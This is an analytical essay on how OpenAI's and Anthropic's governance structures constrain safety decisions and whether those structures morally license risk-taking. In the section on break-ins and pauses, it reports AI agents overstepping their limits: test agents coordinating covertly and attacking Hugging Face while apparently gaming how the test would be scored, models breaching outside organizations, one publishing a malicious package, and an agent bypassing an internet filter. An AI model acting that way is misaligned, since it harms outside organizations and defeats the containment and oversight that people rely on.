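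The nonprofit's board had legal control over the subsidiary. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

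People still dispute why the directors acted. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board had full legal power over the chief executive but could not enforce its decision, because the employees were willing to leave with him.

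### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that it needed more capital than expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

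OpenAI completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). Investors got ordinary shares, and OpenAI dropped the cap on their returns, which it had once described as a protection against reckless releases.

The attorneys general attached conditions in return for not opposing the change. Those that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced included the following.

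- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
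- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than the balancing that Delaware normally requires of benefit corporations, and the third gives the foundation a direct veto. But seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board when the recapitalization closed, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Halting an important release would also reduce the value of the foundation's stake, although that money is for charity, not the directors.

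Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to undo the conversion. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The dismissal did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. In June the company filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing but said it had not decided when to go ahead.

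### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and organized it as a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) states that its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that benefit-corporation status lets directors serve the public but does not make them answerable to it. Anthropic therefore added a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company.

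The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Under an earlier certificate of incorporation, examined in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (ailabwatch), the trust gained the right to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three of five that November. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats in October 2026 but had left one vacant, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats rather than a majority. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. If the board split three against three, the chief executive could break the tie.

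Stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees, according to statements by Anthropic and its lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The lawyers called this a failsafe that protects stockholders, and Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. But Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how large that majority must be. In the October analysis, loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

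### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on June 1, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing, it gave its founders a single new Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters no matter how many ordinary shares the company sells. The table lists the classes of stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

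| Who holds it | Class | Voting power | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with a condition on one seat | None |
| The seven founders, through a company they control | F | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| Other employees | E | Certain limited matters | None |
| Public investors | A | One vote per share | Yes |
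| Mainly business partners | N | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Unlike the trustees, the founders also own ordinary shares. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each had just over 240 million, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give 80% to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust has power over four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three outright, and that other shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which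 the founders are likely to control.

Because Anthropic's trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Suppose Anthropic's trustees think a planned model is too dangerous to release. They cannot block it, because the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They cannot dismiss the chief executive either (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They can replace their three directors with people who share their view, but those three would still need a fourth vote on the seven-member board to stop the release. OpenAI's foundation can stop a model more directly,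 but Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the managers they oversee.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if they act together with employees, according to thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most say would be those who had given up the most. If enough founders leave, their special share lapses and the trust gains power.

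Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The arrangement protects the company from investors who want faster profits. It also gives more power to some of the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. Head Topics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

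### Commitments and conduct since 2018

The table lists the main promises, reversals, incidents and pauses at the two companies. The last column gives any role that a charter, nonprofit or trust is known to have played. Boards do most of their work in private, so "none known" does not mean directors had no influence.

| Date | Company | What happened | Part played by the charter, nonprofit or trust |
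|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Promises to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | The promise is in the Charter |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Promises 20% of its computing power to a new safety team | None known |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | None known |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Dismisses and then reinstates Altman | The nonprofit's board dismissed him |
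| May 2024 | OpenAI | Disbands the safety team, which reportedly never got the computing power | None known |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Removes the cap on investors' returns and accepts new safety conditions | The nonprofit kept control, and the attorneys general set the conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | The policy required the board to consult the trust |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Leaves the stop-and-assist promise out of its new principles | The Charter still contained the promise |
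| July 2026 | OpenAI | Discovers that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face | None known |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Discloses that its models broke into three organizations | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some training for two weeks | None known |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Reports halting some tests and pausing riskier training | None known |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a wider pause and reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None known |
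| November 2026 | Anthropic | Lists its shares and promises to take as long as safety requires | The trust kept its Class T share, and the founders gained Class F |

### Promises that the companies weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

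OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That could explain why it closed the team, but not why it had refused the requests. The company could argue that it had until 2027 to keep its promise, though it is hard to see how it could have done so after disbanding the team. This is better evidence of loosening than most changes of wording, because the promise included a number and people inside the company could see whether OpenAI was meeting it.

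OpenAI has also rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years, eventually removing the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the removal to the 2024 version, which cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics can reasonably see this as a sign of the company's priorities, but it is weak evidence about its conduct. Conditions set by the attorneys general in October 2025 require directors to put the mission first on safety questions, so OpenAI's legal duties became stricter in one respect despite the vaguer mission statement.

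The status of the stop-and-assist promise is unclear. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June. Earlier in April, Altman had written that AGI was like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and had proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Euronews took this as a clue to why OpenAI was putting less emphasis on AGI, but Altman's comment doesn't directly explain why the company would drop the promise.

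Anthropic's reversal was more explicit. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

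Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The argument is serious because a pause by a careful company could leave the most powerful models in less careful hands. But any company in a close race can make the same argument, and Anthropic's promise now applies least when competition is most intense. In its Charter, OpenAI had responded to the same fear of a race by promising to stop competing.

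The trust may have influenced the decision, because the earlier policy required the board to consult it before approving changes. The trustees have not made their advice public. The change went ahead when the trust had held the right to elect a majority of the board for more than a year, but this does not show whether the trust objected, agreed or improved the new version.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

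In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Between July 11 and 13, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's account appears in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

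METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests going back to April. It blamed mistakes in the test setup. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

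These disclosures are evidence that both companies failed to contain dangerous tests. They are weaker evidence that executives knowingly accepted the danger, because nobody is known to have chosen to attack an outside organization. Staff made the relevant decisions earlier, when they chose how to isolate the agents, how closely to watch them and whether to run the tests at all. Learning why they chose as they did would require internal records that neither company has released.

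### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies slowed some of their work after the break-ins. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

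On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier ones in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards.

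OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Shelving it was probably expensive for a company competing for customers and preparing for a possible listing. But the decision may have delayed OpenAI only briefly, since thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 after Anthropic published its filing in late October.

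The foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the power to order OpenAI to shelve the model. It is not known whether it did, or whether management acted before the committee had to. A committee order would show that the mission lock worked, but executives acting voluntarily could have been motivated by their own caution or fear of another public incident. Similarly, Anthropic has not attributed its August pause to the trust.

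### Anthropic's promise to set its own pace

In September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. thezvi reads Anthropic's later filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown in frontier development, because the company regards the other measures as useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

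On the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This could be consistent with the filing if Anthropic means to delay its own models when they are unsafe but not to wait for the rest of the industry. The promise is harder to reconcile with the February policy, which allows Anthropic to continue without adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead.

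A long pause would now be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it could cover that year's payments without any revenue, but its total commitments were nearly seven times its reserves. Amodei argued that the money from the listing would strengthen the company's resolve to do the right thing. The money also makes a short pause easier to afford, although Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to one.

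## Does moral licensing explain risk-taking by AI firms?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about safety and later weakened them. Their missions could have made them laxer, but strong competition could lead any company to do the same. No published study seems to have tested whether a charter, benefit-corporation status or a trust makes an AI company take more risk than it otherwise would.

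### What critics and former employees claim

It is hard to find anyone who makes the full claim outright, but some former employees come close. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, translates his posts as saying that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. According to the same translation, he said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

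If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff use their own sense of responsibility as a reason to do dangerous work. This resembles moral licensing, but he did not say the company's trust or its past good deeds made anyone less careful. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, has written about how to distinguish a justified race to build advanced AI from self-delusion. People can delude themselves about their own judgment without having done anything good first.

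Other critics argue that a company's safety work is mostly for show, and that its employees find a moral reason for whatever the company has already decided. On this view, the safety work does not cause the risk-taking, so the behavior would be hypocrisy or rationalization rather than moral licensing. Biddle, writing about companies that advertise their ethics offices, argues that an office with real power is not merely symbolic. But an office without power does not necessarily license bad behavior, since the company might have behaved just as badly without one.

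### The argument in four steps

The licensing argument can be set out as follows.

1. A mission structure makes staff, leaders or outsiders think better of the company or of the people who run it.
2. This moral standing makes them more willing to approve or excuse dangerous work.
3. Neither the wish to live up to the mission nor the structure's legal limits cancel this effect.
4. The company therefore takes more risk than it would without the structure.

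There is some evidence that these structures improve a company's moral standing. Vox's 2023 article on Anthropic, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, called it remarkable that the founders were handing control of their board to experts who would "help keep them ethical". In experiments by Perkins and colleagues, people who imagined running a company also felt more moral when it beat its social targets.

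The structure is harder to separate from the rest of a company's reputation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had studied AI risk, to help design Claude's character. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety, but he worried that his decision would signal more approval than he felt and lead people to put too much faith in the company. A company can therefore gain standing from the people it hires, and might keep much of that standing if the trust disappeared.

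The evidence that moral standing makes people more willing to do dangerous work is weak. Average effects corrected for publication bias range from about zero to 0.2 standard deviations, and none of the experiments involved decisions about releasing a powerful AI model. The few public statements by AI staff also do not clearly fit the theory. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Fortune (2026). He does not think the work is harmless, but he may still think it is right to do, and licensing could affect that judgment without changing his estimate of the danger.

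A public argument between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, looks more like a moral balance sheet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Calvin listed reasons to doubt the company's caution, including about $500 billion of computing deals and its decision to drop its promise to pause. Amodei replied with a list of good deeds, such as supporting the California safety law SB 53, delaying the release of the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these required substantial sacrifices.

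Anyone accused of not caring about safety would naturally point to the times he had given something up for it, so Amodei's list doesn't by itself show that he was drawing on moral credits. It would be evidence of licensing only if having done these things had made him more willing to approve something risky later. Some of them may have had the opposite effect, since Gneezy and colleagues' theory predicts that costly good deeds make people more consistent.

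Consistency and legal limits probably cancel licensing in some companies but not in others. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied developers who used a decision method from business ethics called RESOLVEDD. The developers took more responsibility for ethical problems, even though they had no motivation of their own to use the method. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of licensing, because people have little reason to feel virtuous about using an ethics tool they did not want to use.

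Promises can also work because breaking them brings penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race between AI developers who can choose to commit to safety. When other developers or an institution punished those who broke their commitments, the commitments led to good outcomes for society in every scenario modeled, even if the developers did not care about safety. But Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, so the result gives little reason to rely on promises without penalties.

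OpenAI's foundation has the legal power to stop a release, so a small licensing effect would be easier to counteract there than at Anthropic. But the foundation would have to use that power, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

There is no direct evidence that the structures increase risk. Whether Anthropic takes more risk than it would without its trust is also a separate question from whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it, though people often confuse the two. The trust could make Anthropic more careful even if the company's existence speeds up the race between AI companies. Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with the company, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if he is wrong, the trust may have done no harm.

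### Competition and revenue

Competition can explain much of the risk-taking without reference to virtue. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model in which developers race to build a new AI system. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. If safety reduces performance only slightly, developers remain careful even when evenly matched. If it reduces performance a lot, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to spend less on safety.

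*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three pressures in the race to develop frontier AI. Companies value early returns more than later ones, they bear only part of the harm they might cause, and they want the prize before a rival gets it. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share a risk of disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and agreeing on a slower pace is harder when they can hide what their systems can do.

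*The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that people building AI agents were motivated to fix risks that affected a product's success, such as poor performance. They were less motivated when a risk competed with product goals, cost money to fix or seemed outside their responsibility. These are ordinary business pressures, although a trust could add to the last one if staff came to see safety as the trustees' job.

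A good mission may not protect a company from this pressure. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models a developer whose funders would accept lower profits for the sake of safety. In the model, the developer cannot minimize the harm from unrestricted products released by for-profit rivals, even if safe products are possible. This result gives reason to doubt that mission structures can make the industry safe, but it doesn't suggest that they make the companies that adopt them worse.

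If competition causes the risk-taking, a company that gets well ahead of its rivals should become more careful, since it has more time and less to lose by waiting. If people instead feel licensed by the company's mission, they should remain lax even with a comfortable lead. Competition should also affect Google and Meta in much the same way as companies with trusts.

### The belief that careful developers should lead

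Many people at Anthropic may sincerely believe that the world is safer if careful companies build the most powerful models. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued in its new policy that if it stopped while others continued, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The Mint column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why an explosion in AI capabilities would be safer just because it began at a well-meaning company.

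The argument depends on Anthropic really being more careful than its rivals. Employees might believe this because they have compared the companies' tests, security and release decisions. But if they believe it mainly because Anthropic has a trust and a noble mission, they are relying on moral credentials, and their sincere belief is part of the licensing.

Researchers could tell whether employees rely on evidence or on the company's virtue by seeing what changes their minds. If the company weakens a safety promise or loses control of a test without a good explanation, employees who rely on evidence should become less confident, but those who rely on its virtue may not. Carlsmith seems aware of the danger. He says working at Anthropic could distort his views because his colleagues may share the same opinions and because he would own equity in the company, and he planned to stay in touch with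 people who disagreed.

The belief also justifies only some kinds of risk. An executive who thinks careful companies must stay at the frontier has a reason to release a model early if a rival is about to overtake his company, but not to overcharge customers or hide an accident. He should also welcome rules that slow everyone down equally. If he opposed such rules, or became careless about matters that did not affect the race, the belief would not explain his behavior, though licensing or ordinary self-interest might.

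### Charters that follow dangerous plans

Companies that plan to build potentially dangerous AI need a trust to guard against catastrophe, while a company that makes accounting software does not. We would therefore expect mission structures and dangerous work to go together even if the structures had no effect. This is reverse causation, since the plan to do dangerous work leads the company to adopt the structures. It could adopt them honestly or as strategic credentialing.

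If reverse causation is the explanation, firms adopt the structure because they already have risky plans, so the plans should be older than the structure and adopting it should not make them riskier. OpenAI was already working on advanced AI before it published its Charter in 2018. Anthropic has been a benefit corporation since its founding, so there is no earlier period to compare. A study of OpenAI's records could show whether its staff became more willing to accept danger after 2018, but its models were also improving quickly by then, so the earlier decisions would be about weaker models and not comparable to the later ones.

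The table sets out what each explanation predicts. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | What should change the amount of risk | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Reminding people of the company's mission or good deeds | A rival falling behind |
| Competition and revenue | A rival catching up, or safety becoming more expensive | Reminding people of the mission |
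| Belief in careful leaders | Evidence that rivals are just as careful, or an agreement that slows everyone | Praise for unrelated good deeds |
| Reverse causation | A change in the company's technical plans | Adopting a charter for plans already made |
| Risk compensation | Safeguards becoming more or less effective | Who deserves the credit for the safeguards |

### When safeguards could increase total risk

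Risk compensation needs some arithmetic, because people can respond to a safeguard by doing more and still end up safer. Suppose safeguards reduce the risk per unit of activity by a share s, and activity then grows by a share g. Total risk rises only if

(1 − s) × (1 + g) > 1

which is the same as

g > s ÷ (1 − s)

In an invented example, a company runs 100 tests of AI agents a month, each with a 1% chance of letting an agent escape onto the internet, so it can expect one escape a month. It then adds safeguards that cut the chance by 30%, to 0.7%. If it now runs 130 tests a month, it can expect 0.91 escapes, so it is safer even though it is doing more. At 160 tests, it can expect 1.12. The break-even point is about 143 tests, so activity has to grow by more than about 43% to outweigh a 30% cut in risk. If the safeguards halved the risk, activity would have to more than double.

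AI companies can quickly grow by 43%, but the safeguards may cause little of that growth. Suppose customer demand would have led the company to run 150 tests even without the safeguards, with 1.5 expected escapes. If the safeguards encourage it to run 160 tests, it can expect 1.12 escapes. That is more than it expected at 100 tests but fewer than it would have expected without the safeguards, which caused only ten of the extra tests.

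The same calculation applies to licensing. If a trust leads to safeguards that cut the risk per test by 30%, but also makes staff feel virtuous enough to run 25% more tests, total risk still falls by 12.5%.

Safeguards can also change how much harm a failure does. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. If safeguards make an AI failure 30% less likely but lead the company to use a model whose failure would do 50% more harm, the expected harm rises by 5%. The climbing example is more extreme because the chalk only postpones a certain fall. A safeguard that might prevent the failure altogether, as many are meant to, could easily be worth having.

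Moving faster is not always riskier, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes the risk that builds up each month a model is in use from the risk of training a more capable one. Suppose the monthly risk is 0.1% and the training risk is 2%. Training the new model after ten months then carries a total risk of about 3%, and waiting 20 months raises it to about 4%. If the extra ten months also let safety researchers cut the training risk to 1%, the total falls back to about 3%, and any larger cut makes the slower pace safer.

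A company's speed alone is therefore poor evidence of licensing. An executive who argues for moving faster may be making excuses or may have a reasonable estimate of how these risks compare.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta build advanced AI without a benefit corporation or a trust like Anthropic's, yet tests of their models also led to breaches in 2026. A company can therefore lose control of a test without having a special mission structure, which counts against treating the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as evidence of licensing. Licensing remains possible because mission structures could still make such breaches more frequent.

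To find out, researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran and how dangerous those tests were. A company with six breaches in 1,000 tests has a lower rate than one with two in 100, but a list of incidents would make it look three times worse. Companies that look harder for breaches, or are more willing to disclose them, will appear less safe.

Google has also made virtuous commitments. It published a set of AI principles in 2018, and in 2025 it removed a promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke accepted norms. Comparing Google with Anthropic therefore means comparing two companies with different commitments, rather than one with a moral commitment and one without.

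xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at first looks like a better test because it gave up its legal status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024. If the status had licensed its staff, they should have become more careful afterward. But xAI made the change quietly, so many of them may not have known about it. The company was also barely a year old and growing fast, and soon had much more powerful models to make decisions about. Any change in its conduct could have many other causes.

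Even a perfect pattern among these five companies would not be strong evidence. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were the two biggest risk-takers. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this would happen one time in ten even if risk-taking had nothing to do with mission structures. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. More incidents from the same five companies would not help much, because incidents at one company share the same managers, systems and rules.

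OpenAI and Anthropic are not fully independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies share many beliefs about AI, so similarities in their behavior may be due more to their people than to their structures.

### How researchers could test the claim

In the most direct test, researchers would remind some employees, chosen at random, of the mission structure before a hypothetical decision. All participants would read about a model that had passed most of its safety tests but behaved strangely in one. They would then choose between releasing it now and testing it for another month, and say how dangerous they thought an immediate release would be.

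Before the decision, one group would read about the moral purpose of the company's trust, another about the trust's power to catch mistakes, and a third about something neutral, such as the company's offices. If the group that read about the moral purpose released the model more often than the neutral group, that would be evidence of licensing. If only the group that read about the trust's power released it more often, risk compensation would be a more likely explanation. If reading about the moral purpose made people delay more often, that would be moral consistency.

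The danger ratings would help show whether any license worked through credits or credentials. Since a release can seem dangerous but still justified, the researchers should ask separately whether it would be wrong.

If the effect is as small as 0.11, the experiment would need nearly 4,000 volunteers, and few AI companies could supply that many. Researchers could reduce the number by asking each person about several releases, which would measure that person's caution more precisely. Staff who already think about the trust every day might not respond to a reminder, so a null result would not show that the trust had never affected them.

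Another experiment could test whether outsiders are more lenient toward a company with a trust. Safety researchers, journalists and officials would read the same account of a failed test and recommend a penalty. Some would read that the company had a trust, and others that it was an ordinary corporation. If the first group recommended lower penalties, that would suggest that a company with a trust gets some of the insurance-like protection Godfrey described. This experiment would be easier to run because it requires no cooperation from the AI companies, but it would not show that executives take more risks in response to the leniency.

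Researchers could also study real decisions before and after a structure changes, using other companies to account for industry trends. Suppose a company adopts a trust, and the time it spends testing each model then falls from 30 days to 20. Over the same period, testing time at similar companies without a trust falls from 28 days to 21. The trust can then explain at most about three days of the ten-day drop, unless something else happened to the company at the same time.

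Risk-taking by AI firms usually has another explanation. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 also gave investors ordinary shares, and Anthropic gave its founders more voting power just before it listed. Researchers could partly separate the effects of such changes from moral licensing by comparing decisions within a company. If a trust reviews public releases but not internal use of the same models, its legal power should mainly affect the releases, whereas a general feeling of virtue should affect both.

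Studying smaller AI companies would give researchers enough cases to distinguish an effect from chance. Hundreds of these companies handle private data or give medical and financial advice, and some adopt benefit-corporation status several years after they start. Researchers could track how security failures and complaints change after a company adopts the status, and compare this with the change over the same period at companies that adopt it later. The results might not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose mistakes are more dangerous.

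Studying the largest companies would require internal records of who proposed a release, who objected, what the tests showed and whether anyone mentioned the mission. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to bring in could collect these records for every decision, including those that never lead to an incident.
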